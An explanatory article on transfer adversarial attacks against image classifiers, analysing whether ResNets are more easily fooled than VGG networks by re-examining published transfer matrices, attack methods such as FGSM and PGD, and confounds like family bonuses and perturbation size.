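# Why ResNets appear more susceptible to transfer attacks than VGG networks

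## Transfer attacks and the two network families

In a transfer attack, an attacker tries to fool one neural network with an input prepared on another. Most research on these attacks concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture a label such as "dog" or "truck". Two designs common in this research are VGG networks, from 2014, which are plain stacks of layers, and ResNets, from 2015, which add shortcuts that carry the signal around some of the layers. Some experiments have found ResNets easier to fool this way than VGG networks. The question is whether the difference comes from the ResNet design or from something that accompanied it.

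### How an attacker builds an adversarial example

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a network mislabel it. They found the change by maximising the network's prediction error. The same change could also fool a different network trained on a different part of the data.

An image with such a change is an adversarial example. Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, a study of transfer between many networks, define it formally. Take an image x with true label t, and add a change δ to get x′ = x + δ. Then x′ is adversarial for a classifier f if

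f(x) = t, f(x′) ≠ t, and the size of δ is at most ε.

The bound ε is the perturbation budget. "Size" usually means the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. The main alternative is the L2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change. Ravikumar and colleagues set ε at 8/255 for pixel values between 0 and 1, so no red, green or blue value could change by more than 8 of its 255 steps. The condition f(x) = t excludes images the network already misclassifies. Without it, those mistakes would count as successful attacks, and less accurate networks would look more vulnerable than they are.

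In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows how the error responds to each pixel value. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights. Some black-box attackers estimate the target's gradient by sending it many queries, but Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* that this is inefficient and may expose the attack. A transfer attacker runs a white-box attack on another network, called the source model (or, in many papers, the surrogate), and submits the result to the target model. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) describe this attacker as someone who may know only the target's rough architecture and its training data.

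The simplest white-box recipe is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here L is the loss, θ the network's weights and y the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which the loss rises and how steeply. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly ε, up or down. Goodfellow and colleagues expected such a crude step to work because they thought networks behave almost linearly. If a linear unit has n inputs and weights of average size m, moving every input by ε in the worst direction shifts its output by εmn. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, so with ε at 8/255 the shift is about 4,700 times the average weight size. On a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10,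 a collection of 32×32 photographs in ten classes, FGSM with ε = 0.1 raised one convolutional network's error rate to 87.15%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes the same step many times, with a smaller step size α:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₖ, y)))

The projection Π moves any pixel value more than ε from the original back to the edge of the budget. The attack often starts from a random point inside the budget. If it starts from x instead and takes one step with α = ε, it is the same as FGSM. Ravikumar and colleagues ran 40 steps of 0.01. A value that starts at its original level and keeps moving in one direction reaches the limit of about 0.031 on the fourth step, so most of the steps are spent adjusting values whose best direction changes as other values change.

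Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their conjecture concerns attacks on the network that supplies the gradients, however, and Wang and colleagues point out that white-box methods, including PGD, often transfer poorly to other networks.

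*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) proposes an attack with no fixed budget. Its most common version searches for the change of smallest Euclidean length that makes the source network give a wrong label. The confidence parameter κ sets how far the wrong label's logit (its raw score, before the network turns scores into probabilities) must exceed every other logit.

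Raising κ can greatly increase transfer. Among CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 networks trained with stochastic gradient descent and differing only in their random starting weights, Ravikumar and colleagues found that 3.85% of the examples transferred at κ = 0 and 82.91% at κ = 30. The changes to the images also grew, from an average Euclidean length of 0.178 to 0.991. However, the same κ can be harder to reach on one network than on another. Doubling all of a network's logits doubles every gap between them without changing any label, and *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) criticises κ for this reason. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) ran into this problem when they attacked 18 image classifiers. At κ = 40 the attack almost never succeeded on a small network, a MobileNet, even though it was among the easiest of the 18 to fool with small changes. Examples built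 on a VGG network and on a ResNet at the same κ are therefore not necessarily equally strong.

The definition above counts any wrong label as a success, which makes the attack untargeted. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label beforehand, and the example transfers only if the target model returns that label. This is much harder, and Su and colleagues found that targeted FGSM succeeded less than 3% of the time even on the network that supplied the gradient. Untargeted and targeted transfer rates are therefore not comparable.

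### What separates a VGG network from a ResNet

VGG is named after Oxford's Visual Geometry Group, where Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) wrote *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. They tested how depth affects accuracy on ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and kept the rest of the design simple. The network is a stack of convolutions, layers that slide small filters across the image. Each filter covers 3×3 positions, and three such layers in a row cover the same area as one layer of 7×7 filters but use fewer weights. Five pooling layers within the stack each halve the height and width by keeping the largest value in every 2×2 window. The network ends with three fully connected layers of 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 units, which hold roughly 124 million of the 138 million weights in the 16-layer version. The published versions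 have 11 to 19 layers with weights and no batch normalisation (BN), a layer that rescales activations using the statistics of the current batch of images.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, began from a puzzle about depth. A plain network of 34 layers did worse on ImageNet than a plain network of 18, with a top-1 error (the share of images whose first-choice label is wrong) of 28.54% against 27.94%. Overfitting could not explain this, because the deeper network was also worse on its own training images. Their remedy was to build the network from blocks that compute

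z + f(z)

where z is the block's input and f is the residual module, two or three convolutions with BN after each. The skip connection is the path that carries z past the module to the addition. If the best thing a block can do is nothing, training only has to push f towards zero. Where a block changes the size of its data, a 1×1 convolution on the skip connection can make the two terms match. With the skips in place the 34-layer error fell to 25.03%. After the last block the network averages each channel over the whole image (global average pooling) and passes the averages to a single fully connected layer.

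ResNets and VGG networks differ in much more than skip connections. The table lists the differences between one typical member of each family, using the ImageNet versions. The figures come from the two original papers, except for the ResNet's parameter count, which Su and colleagues give for a slightly later version of the design.

| | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Path of the signal | each layer feeds only the next | a skip connection around every residual module |
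| Normalisation | none | BN after each convolution |
| Layers with weights | 16 | 50 |
| First layer | 3×3 convolution at full resolution | 7×7 convolution that halves the resolution |
| Later convolutions | 3×3 | modules of 1×1, 3×3 and 1×1 |
| Most channels in a layer | 512 | 2,048 |
| Reduction of the image | five max-pooling layers | convolutions that move two pixels at a time, and one max-pooling layer |
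| Between the last convolution and the output layer | two fully connected layers of 4,096 units | global average pooling |
| Parameters | 138 million | about 26 million |
| Multiply-adds per image | 15.3 billion | 3.8 billion |
| Dropout (switching off random units in training) | half the units in two layers | none |
| Weight decay (penalty on large weights) | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.01 | 0.1 |
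| Starting weights | partly copied from an 11-layer VGG | random |
| Top-1 error on ImageNet | 28.07% | 22.85% |

Some of the differences in the table are easy to remove. Many researchers now use VGG versions with BN, and Ravikumar and colleagues tested VGG networks with and without it. They also trained their networks themselves, using a common learning-rate schedule and, for those trained by stochastic gradient descent, the same weight decay. An experimenter who downloads published weights cannot control these settings. The other differences in the table remain. The plain networks in the original ResNet paper allow a much cleaner comparison, because they have BN and the same layout, depth and width as their ResNet counterparts and lack only the skip connections. At 18 layers, the two also have nearly equal errors, 27.94% for the plain network and 27.88% for the ResNet. However, Kaiming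 He and colleagues built these pairs to study training and did not attack them.

ResNet names are less precise on CIFAR-10. He et al. designed separate small ResNets for that dataset, with 6n+2 layers for a whole number n, which rules out 18 and 34 layers. A "ResNet-18" on CIFAR-10 is presumably the ImageNet layout adjusted for 32×32 images, and different studies may have adjusted it differently.

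### Reading a transfer matrix

Transfer studies report their results as a transfer matrix, with source models as rows and target models as columns. Each cell holds a transfer rate, the share of the source's adversarial examples that also fool the target. Ravikumar and colleagues computed this rate only on images that both networks labeled correctly before the attack. Su and colleagues used each source's successful adversarial examples for their main results, and checked those results on the 327 images that all 18 of their networks labeled correctly.

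Here is a small matrix with invented percentages. It leaves out the diagonal, where a network would be attacking itself.

| Source ↓ / Target → | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | VGG-19 | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | – | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| ResNet-34 | 80 | – | 40 | 60 |
| VGG-19 | 60 | 60 | – | 60 |
| Column average | 70 | 70 | 40 | |

An attacker would choose a source with a high row average, and a defender would choose a target with a low column average. By these averages, the three networks are equally good sources, but the ResNets are much easier targets than VGG-19.

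Both readings are weaker than they look. Attacks between the ResNets raise their column averages, since examples usually transfer best within a family, and the table has no other VGG network besides VGG-19. Without the two 80% cells for those attacks, the ResNet averages drop from 70% to 60%. VGG-19's examples still transfer to the ResNets 60% of the time, while the ResNets' examples transfer to VGG-19 40% of the time. This difference could mean that ResNets are easy targets, or that VGG-19 is a good source whose examples would fool almost any network. Distinguishing the two explanations requires testing examples from a third family on both the ResNets and VGG-19.

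How easily a network is fooled by other networks' adversarial examples is thus a separate question from how well its own examples transfer, and much of the literature is about the second. Su and colleagues found that examples from VGG networks transferred well to all the other models they tested, while most examples from other networks transferred only within their own family. Wang and colleagues used the skip connections of a source ResNet to craft examples that transfer better. Neither result alone settles whether a ResNet is a poor choice for a defender.

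Ravikumar and colleagues concluded that "ResNets are easier targets" and that defenders should avoid them, citing skip connections as the reason. A competing explanation is that ResNets rely on non-robust features, some of which VGG networks may not learn. These features are patterns that predict the label in natural images but that a small perturbation can reverse. Other possible causes are the higher accuracy of ResNets, batch normalisation, and the distance between ordinary images and the decision boundary (the surface where the predicted label changes). The cause might also be how the experimenters trained their networks rather than the architecture.

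## The experiments in which ResNets were the easier targets

The claim that ResNets are easier targets comes mainly from one experiment in *TREND*. Ravikumar and colleagues at Purdue University wanted to build ensembles, groups of networks that vote on each label. An ensemble adds little protection if an image that fools one member also fools the rest, so they measured how well adversarial examples transfer between many kinds of network. They compared architectures in one part of this work, and in other parts varied the random starting weights, the optimiser, and the numerical precision of the inputs and of the networks.

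### The TREND experiment

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a companion dataset with 100 classes), they compared ResNets of 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers with VGG-11 and VGG-19, using each VGG network both with and without BN. On ImageNet, they used ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-101, VGG-11 and VGG-19. They also included a wide ResNet-50, which has more channels per layer, and a DenseNet-121, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block.

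For the CIFAR experiments, the researchers trained each network for 400 epochs (passes through the training data) on 45,000 images and kept the weights that scored best on another 5,000. The learning rate started at 0.01 and fell tenfold after 60% of training and again after 80%. They trained five copies of each architecture from different random seeds and averaged the results, so one unusually weak copy could not have produced the pattern alone.

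The ImageNet comparison is weaker evidence. Ravikumar and colleagues do not report the spread across seeds. They also give two accuracies for an unmodified ResNet-18 on ImageNet, 69.76% in the architecture comparison and 55.73% in the experiments on input precision. The two experiments presumably used different weights, so the training recipe in the paper may not describe both.

For each pair of networks they ran 40 steps of PGD on the source, with ε = 8/255, and computed

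TM = f_st / f_ss

This is the transfer rate from the previous section. The attack fooled the source on f_ss images, and f_st of those also fooled the target. For example, when they attacked one CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and tested the attacked images on another, the attack fooled the source on 9,085 of the 10,000 test images on average. Of these, 8,166 also fooled the second network, which gives a TM of about 90%.

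They presented the results as matrices, with darker cells for higher transfer. On both CIFAR datasets the ResNet columns were the darkest, so the attacks fooled ResNets more often than VGG networks when averaged over all sources. Examples made on VGG networks also fooled ResNets more often than examples made on ResNets fooled VGG networks. On CIFAR-100 this asymmetry appears both in a matrix computed on 1,000 images and in one averaged over the five seeds. On ImageNet the pattern held only "to certain extent". Their ResNets were also more accurate than their VGG networks on both CIFAR datasets, which could be a cause of the difference in transfer.

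### An earlier sign on handwritten digits

Three years earlier, Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, found a similar pattern on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their plain network had three convolutional layers and an output layer. Their ResNet was about as small and had a single skip connection. They built each network twice, once with ordinary ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, and once with bounded ReLUs, which also cap large values.

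They attacked with one step of FGSM at ε = 0.1, about three times the budget in *TREND*, and reported each target's accuracy on the altered images. The table converts these accuracies into the percentage of images that each target mislabeled.

| Source ↓ / Target → | Plain, ReLU | Plain, bounded | ResNet, ReLU | ResNet, bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, ReLU | 26.12 | 9.84 | 10.51 | 11.74 |
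| Plain, bounded | 6.00 | 12.26 | 9.27 | 9.98 |
| ResNet, ReLU | 5.54 | 6.35 | 38.12 | 24.06 |
| ResNet, bounded | 5.79 | 6.09 | 21.30 | 41.49 |

On average, the ResNets mislabeled 10.4% of the adversarial examples made on the plain networks, while the plain networks mislabeled 5.9% of those made on the ResNets. Transfer was by far the highest between the two ResNets, which mislabeled 22.7% of each other's examples, compared with 7.9% for the two plain networks.

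Zantedeschi and colleagues compared a ResNet with a plain network to test whether adversarial examples work by switching off units that the network needs. If they do, skip connections should help, because they carry earlier signals past the inactive units. The ResNet resisted attack no better than the plain network. They inferred that small errors grow as they pass through the layers, although they did not measure that growth.

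The result is limited evidence about VGG networks because the network compared with the ResNet had only three convolutional layers and was not a VGG network. The ResNet also differed from it in more than the skip connection. The percentages include digits that the target would have mislabeled without any attack, whereas *TREND*'s metric excludes them. The table does not include the spread across training runs, so some of the smaller differences might not hold after retraining.

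### How equally weak targets can produce the same pattern

A transfer rate depends on the source, on the target and on how closely the two are related. A simple way to separate these influences is to write the rate as a sum:

rate = a + b + c

Here a is the strength of the source, b is the weakness of the target, and c is a bonus that applies only when both belong to the same family. Real rates cannot exceed 100%, so the three parts will not always add up this neatly, but the sum is good enough to show what a column average can hide. With R for ResNets and V for VGG networks, the four kinds of transfer are:

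- ResNet to ResNet: a_R + b_R + c_R
- VGG to ResNet: a_V + b_R
- ResNet to VGG: a_R + b_V
- VGG to VGG: a_V + b_V + c_V

Now average each column, giving the two source families equal weight. The ResNet column comes to b_R + (a_R + a_V + c_R)/2 and the VGG column to b_V + (a_R + a_V + c_V)/2. The source strengths cancel when we subtract, which leaves

column gap = (b_R − b_V) + (c_R − c_V)/2

The first term is the difference in target weakness, which is what a defender wants to know. The second is half the difference between the family bonuses. If attacks transfer especially well between ResNets, their column average rises even when they are no weaker against attacks from other networks.

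The difference in transfer between the two directions is ambiguous, as in the earlier matrix. VGG-to-ResNet transfer minus ResNet-to-VGG transfer equals (b_R − b_V) + (a_V − a_R), where a is a family's strength as a source and b is its weakness as a target. The difference is therefore positive if VGG networks are better sources and both families are equally weak targets.

An invented example makes this concrete. Let both families be equally weak targets, with b = 0.4. Let VGG networks be the better sources, with a_V = 0.2 and a_R = 0, and let ResNets have the larger family bonus, with c_R = 0.5 and c_V = 0.2. The rates are then:

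| Source ↓ / Target → | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| VGG | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Column average | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The ResNet column has the higher average, and attacks transfer better from VGG to ResNet than from ResNet to VGG. Ravikumar and colleagues found the same two patterns on CIFAR, but here, by construction, neither family is the weaker target.

The numbers were chosen to produce this result, but many other choices produce exactly the same four rates. The next table gives three such sets of values. The targets are equally weak in one, ResNets are weaker in another, and VGG networks are weaker in the last.

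| | Equally weak targets | ResNets weaker | VGG networks weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet target weakness, b_R | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| VGG target weakness, b_V | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| ResNet source strength, a_R | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VGG source strength, a_V | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| ResNet family bonus, c_R | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| VGG family bonus, c_V | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

All three columns fit the four rates perfectly, so choosing between them requires either an assumption about the bonuses or a different kind of source. More images or random seeds would only make the rates more precise.

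The equal weighting of the two source families also matters. In the CIFAR experiments each family had four architectures. If an average leaves out transfer between copies of the same architecture, every column contains three sources from the target's own family and four from the other. The gap then becomes

(b_R − b_V) + 3(c_R − c_V)/7 + (a_V − a_R)/7

so a part of the VGG networks' strength as sources now counts towards the apparent weakness of ResNets. In the invented example this changes the gap only slightly, from 0.150 to 0.157. Averages over the ImageNet networks are harder to interpret, because *TREND*'s list has only two VGG networks against three ordinary ResNets and a wide one.

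Sources from the two families can show that ResNets are the weaker targets in one case, when VGG examples fool ResNets more often than they fool other VGG networks. VGG-to-ResNet transfer minus VGG-to-VGG transfer equals (b_R − b_V) − c_V, which is positive in this case. If we assume that the family bonus c_V is never negative, meaning that belonging to the same family never makes transfer harder, then b_R must be greater than b_V.

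The MNIST results pass this test. Examples from the plain ReLU network fooled the other plain network 9.84% of the time and the two ResNets 10.51% and 11.74% of the time. Examples from the bounded plain network fooled the other plain network 6.00% of the time and the ResNets 9.27% and 9.98% of the time. On average, the ResNets were fooled about 2.5 percentage points more often, and their added weakness is greater than that if examples transfer more easily between plain networks because they belong to the same family. The column averages differ by 9.6 points, but most of the excess could come from how well examples from each ResNet fool the other. Some of the 2.5 points could also be ordinary mistakes, if the ResNets were less accurate on unaltered digits.

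In *TREND*, Ravikumar and colleagues compare VGG-to-ResNet with ResNet-to-VGG transfer on CIFAR-100, a comparison that cannot serve as this test. They noticed that transfer within the VGG family raises the averages of the VGG columns. But transfer within the ResNet family raises the ResNet averages too, and the gap depends on which family gains more.

### Whether ResNets have the larger family bonus

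Su and colleagues attacked their ImageNet networks with an iterated version of FGSM. Transfer rates were close to 100% between networks of the same design but different depths, whether they were ResNets, VGG networks or DenseNets. Transfer to other designs could be much lower.

*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports the same effect on ImageNet for two ResNets, two DenseNets and two VGG networks with BN. Iterated FGSM examples made on VGG-13 fooled VGG-16 90.7% of the time, but fooled the four networks from other families only 10.8% to 26.8% of the time. With a single FGSM step, the rates were 58.8% against VGG-16 and 13.8% to 35.5% against the other four. Repeating the step therefore greatly raised the success rate within the VGG family and slightly lowered it on the other networks. The PGD attack in *TREND* also repeats its step, so its examples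 are likely to transfer much better within a family than outside it.

The bonus can explain the gap between the two families' columns only if it is larger for ResNets. The best evidence on this comes from transfer between copies of one architecture. Ravikumar and colleagues made adversarial examples on one network and tested them on another that differed only in its random seed. The table gives their results for networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, both for PGD and for Carlini and Wagner's attack at κ = 30. "Length" is the average Euclidean length of the change to the image.

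| Dataset and network | PGD transfer | PGD length | Carlini–Wagner transfer | Carlini–Wagner length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 89.89% | 1.409 | 82.91% | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 58.57% | 1.566 | 95.06% | 1.185 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 with BN | 83.04% | 1.508 | 86.82% | 1.044 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 88.47% | 1.394 | 82.76% | 0.956 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-11 | 66.44% | 1.515 | 65.21% | 0.872 |
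| CIFAR-100, VGG-11 with BN | 71.50% | 1.446 | 46.85% | 0.817 |

PGD attacks transfer more often between ResNet-18 copies than between VGG-11 copies, on both datasets and whether or not VGG-11 has BN. Random variation between copies is too small to explain the difference. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviations are between 1.1 and 1.7 percentage points, while ResNet-18's transfer rate is 31.3 points higher than VGG-11's without BN and 6.9 points higher than VGG-11's with BN.

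Each of these rates is a sum of source strength, target weakness and bonus, so the rates do not measure the bonus directly. Suppose that ResNets and VGG networks are equally weak as targets, and that VGG networks are at least as strong as ResNets as sources. The second assumption fits the lopsided transfer that Ravikumar and colleagues found. If both hold, the ResNet bonus must exceed the VGG bonus by at least the 31.3-point difference in rates. Half of that difference would add to the column gap and make ResNets look about 16 points weaker as targets than VGG-11. The same reasoning gives about 3 points against VGG-11 with BN. Both figures are only rough guides to the full matrices, which also include transfer between depths, such as from ResNet-18 to ResNet-101.

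The figure for VGG-11 without BN may be low partly because PGD missed adversarial examples on the source network. PGD fooled that network on an average of 7,039 CIFAR-10 images, while Carlini and Wagner's attack at κ = 0 fooled it on 8,477. The largest pixel change in the latter attack averaged 0.032, barely above PGD's limit of 0.031, so PGD probably missed many examples within that limit. ResNet-18 had no such gap, since both attacks fooled it on 9,085 images.

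This problem makes VGG-11 a poor source for PGD for a reason largely unrelated to how similar two VGG-11 networks are. It also affects the metric, because images on which PGD failed against the source are excluded from both f_st and f_ss. The 58.57% therefore describes only the images on which the attack worked. As a share of the 8,477 images known to be attackable, the rate would be about 49%. The comparison with VGG-11 with BN is safer, because PGD succeeded on that network almost as often as Carlini and Wagner's attack.

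The same-family bonuses are also likely to be unequal because transfer rates cannot exceed 100%. Suppose that transfer within both families is close to this ceiling, as Su and colleagues found on ImageNet, and that VGG networks are the stronger sources. VGG examples already do well against every target, so sharing a family with the target can add less to their success rate. Take invented rates of 100% within each family, 70% from VGG to ResNet and 40% from ResNet to VGG. The average rate is then 85% against ResNet targets and 70% against VGG targets. VGG's greater strength as a source is enough to produce this 15-point gap, which is half the difference between the two cross-family rates.

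Su and colleagues provide some independent evidence that VGG networks are strong sources. They report that examples from VGG-16 transferred very well to Inception-v2, which belongs to neither family, while examples from Inception-v2 transferred poorly to VGG networks. This pair alone is as ambiguous as the ResNet and VGG pair, since Inception-v2 might be an easy target. Their broader finding that VGG examples transferred well to every other model is better evidence of source strength.

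### Perturbation size and the choice of budget

Under Carlini and Wagner's attack, the CIFAR-10 order in the table reverses, and copies of VGG-11 fool each other more often than copies of ResNet-18 do. Ravikumar and colleagues report 95.06% for VGG-11 but list 8,055 images as generated and 8,473 as transferred, and the number transferred cannot exceed the number generated. The two counts look transposed. Swapping them gives 8,055 / 8,473, or 95.07%, which agrees with the printed percentage to within rounding.

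Carlini and Wagner's attack changed the images more for VGG-11 than for ResNet-18, so the reversal does not show that VGG-11 has the larger family bonus. The attack has no limit on how much it can change each pixel, and it moved the most-changed pixel value by an average of 0.129 for VGG-11 and 0.086 for ResNet-18. The changes for VGG-11 were also about 20% larger in Euclidean length.

The length of the changes may explain most of the order in the Carlini–Wagner results. Across the six entries in the table, the transfer rate rises with length, from 46.85% at 0.817 to 95.06% at 1.185. On CIFAR-100 the attack made shorter changes on the VGG networks than on ResNet-18, and ResNet-18 again has the highest rate. Six averages from two datasets are too few to establish a rule, but longer changes ought to transfer better. Under PGD, however, ResNet-18 has the highest rate on each dataset even though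 its changes are the shortest, so length cannot explain its lead there.

*How to Choose your Best Allies for a Transferable Attack* (2023) illustrates the general problem with a hypothetical pair of networks, one robust and one weak. Fooling the robust network takes a large change to the input, which will usually fool the weak network too, while the small change that fools the weak network will seldom fool the robust one. The success rates differ sharply because the changes differ in size, so they are weak evidence of whether the source found a direction that suits the target. The paper therefore compares the amount of distortion each attack needs as well as its success rate.

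Attacks that stop as soon as the label changes have the same problem. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the network as linear near the image and steps towards the closest decision boundary. Among CIFAR-10 networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, 15.75% of DeepFool examples transferred between copies of VGG-11 and 5.52% between copies of ResNet-18. Carlini and Wagner's attack, with its confidence parameter κ set to 0, gave 6.32% for VGG-11 and 3.85% for ResNet-18. Ravikumar and colleagues attribute the low rates to examples that are fitted to one network and barely cross its boundary. But both attacks made changes about 70% larger to VGG-11's images, so VGG-11's higher rates do not imply that its copies are more alike.

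PGD gives the fairest comparison of these attacks, because its pixel limit, ε, is the same for every network. But *TREND*'s architecture results under PGD come from a single limit, 8/255, and the order of the networks might differ at another. In an appendix, Ravikumar and colleagues plot the number of transferred images for 20 values of ε and report that the curves cross. They argue in the main text that one value is enough because transfer always rises with ε, but curves that always rise can still cross.

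They also fit each curve with a function that can be written as

f(ε) = A(1 − e^(−kε))

where A is the level that the curve approaches and k sets how quickly it gets there. A pair of networks with a high A and a low k starts behind a pair with a low A and a high k, and later overtakes it. The fit was poor for one of the pairs of most interest here. For transfer from VGG-11 to ResNet-18 it was off by more than 500 images, while for transfer from ResNet-18 to VGG-11 it was off by fewer than 50. The fitted curves are therefore a weak guide to how the lopsidedness between the families changes with the budget.

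### Why the comparison needs outside sources

A source X from neither family avoids most of these difficulties. If X is equally unrelated to ResNets and VGG networks, no family bonus applies. Its examples then fool ResNets at a rate of a_X + b_R and VGG networks at a rate of a_X + b_V, so the difference between the rates is b_R − b_V. In the invented example, X would fool both families equally often if they are equally weak. It would fool ResNets 15 points more often than VGG networks under the values that make ResNets weaker, and 5 points less often under the values that make VGG networks weaker. Adding a row for X to the matrix would therefore distinguish three explanations that the original four rates cannot.

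The design also removes the problem of perturbation size, because both targets receive the same altered images. An attack that works badly on X will lower both rates, but the choice of images will not favour either target if the experimenter uses only images that all the networks labeled correctly beforehand.

*TREND*'s ImageNet list includes one network that is neither a ResNet nor a VGG network, DenseNet-121. Like those in ResNets, its layers receive signals that have bypassed other layers, so its adversarial examples may transfer better to ResNets than to VGG networks. That would look the same as ResNets being weaker targets. With only one such network, the result could also depend on that network in particular.

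Ravikumar and colleagues cite *Skip Connections Matter* (2020) in support of their finding. It compares ways of crafting examples on two sources, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201, and measures their success against seven undefended targets. Examples from DenseNet-201 transferred much better, which the paper attributes to its having about 30 times as many skip connections for the attack to exploit. Like the work of Wang and colleagues, the paper concerns sources rather than targets. If skip connections strengthen ResNets as sources, they should raise ResNet-to-VGG transfer, but that was the lower of the two cross-family rates in *TREND*.

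Early Inception networks would be more neutral sources than DenseNets. They split the signal into parallel branches of convolutions and then rejoin them, so they have neither the single path of a VGG network nor the skip connections of a ResNet.

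## What other transfer measurements show about ResNet and VGG targets

Most tests of ResNets and VGG networks with sources from outside both families come from papers that propose new attacks. These papers usually report how often adversarial examples made on a few source networks fool a standard set of targets, and some of those sets include both a ResNet and a VGG network. Most of this evidence comes from ImageNet, and it does not match the CIFAR pattern. In papers from 2025 and 2026, examples made on an Inception network or a vision transformer fooled a VGG network more often than a ResNet-50.

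### Early measurements on ImageNet

Su and colleagues tested the adversarial examples from each of their 18 networks on the other 17, 306 pairs in all, and drew heatmaps of the transfer rates for each attack. Examples from VGG-16 and VGG-19 transfer well under every attack, which shows as stripes in the heatmaps. Su and colleagues suggest that all the other designs build on VGG's simple convolutions, but they did not test this idea.

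These measurements give much less evidence about which networks were easy to fool. Adversarial examples made on Inception-v2 transferred poorly to VGG networks, but they may have failed against ResNets too, because few examples from outside the VGG family transferred beyond their own family. The poor transfer therefore doesn't show that VGG networks are more resistant than ResNets.

The set-up makes the columns of these heatmaps hard to compare. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the main heatmap for iterated FGSM uses an ε of 0.3, almost ten times the budget in *TREND*. The networks also take images of different sizes. Resizing an adversarial image can weaken it considerably, so Su and colleagues cropped the centre of the image when the target's input was smaller and added a white border when it was larger. A crop from 299×299 to 224×224 keeps only 56% of the pixels, and cropping or adding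 a border can cause mistakes even on images that haven't been attacked.

Their denominator also differs from *TREND*'s because it includes every example made on the source, even those that failed to fool it. They excluded images that the source misclassified, but a target's ordinary mistakes could still count as transfer. As printed, their check on the 327 images that all 18 networks labeled correctly covers accuracy and distortion, not transfer.

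*Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Petrov and Hospedales, 2019) compared VGG networks with Inception networks, not ResNets, so its results don't show whether ResNets or VGG networks are more susceptible to transfer attacks.

The matrix in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* is smaller and easier to interpret. It uses pretrained networks, 5,000 images that all of them labeled correctly, and an ε of 15 on the 0–255 scale. Both VGG networks have batch normalization. The table gives the percentage of iterated FGSM examples that fooled each ResNet and VGG target.

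| Source ↓ / Target → | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | VGG-13 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | – | 43.4 | 58.0 | 51.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 57.2 | – | 41.6 | 40.0 |
| VGG-13 | 26.8 | 10.8 | – | 90.7 |
| VGG-16 | 26.1 | 11.1 | 91.1 | – |
| DenseNet-121 | 63.8 | 50.7 | 58.7 | 57.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 56.3 | 54.6 | 56.0 | 55.9 |

In all four pairs of a ResNet and a VGG network, the ResNet's adversarial examples fooled the VGG network more often than the reverse. The average rates were 47.8% from ResNet to VGG and 18.7% from VGG to ResNet, or 42.2% and 25.3% with a single FGSM step. Ravikumar and colleagues found the opposite asymmetry on CIFAR-100.

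The column averages are also higher for the VGG networks, at about 60% compared with 40% for the ResNets. But the DenseNet rows, whose sources belong to neither family, give almost equal rates of 57.1% against the VGG networks and 56.4% against the ResNets. Most of the 20-point gap in the averages came from the 91% transfer between the two VGG networks and from how rarely VGG examples fooled the ResNets.

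The paper also uses the asymmetry to argue against a common explanation, that adversarial examples transfer between networks with similar decision boundaries. Similarity is symmetric, so it cannot explain why DenseNet-121's examples fooled VGG-13 58.7% of the time while VGG-13's fooled DenseNet-121 only 15.9% of the time. DenseNet-121 must be the stronger source, VGG-13 the weaker target, or both.

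These VGG networks were poor sources outside their own family, whereas those of Su and colleagues were the best of 18. Batch normalisation could explain the difference, as could the budget, which was about five times larger in Su and colleagues' main heatmap. VGG networks are therefore not always strong sources, and attributing *TREND*'s results to strong VGG sources requires evidence from *TREND*'s own networks.

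### Recent examples from outside both families

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (Peng, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compares its attack with six others on 1,000 ImageNet validation images, which the networks classified with nearly 100% accuracy. Each attack could change pixel values by up to 16 on the 0–255 scale, and counted as successful if it changed the target's prediction.

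The simplest of the seven attacks is MI-FGSM, a version of iterated FGSM with momentum. Instead of following only the latest gradient, it keeps a running sum:

gₖ₊₁ = μgₖ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

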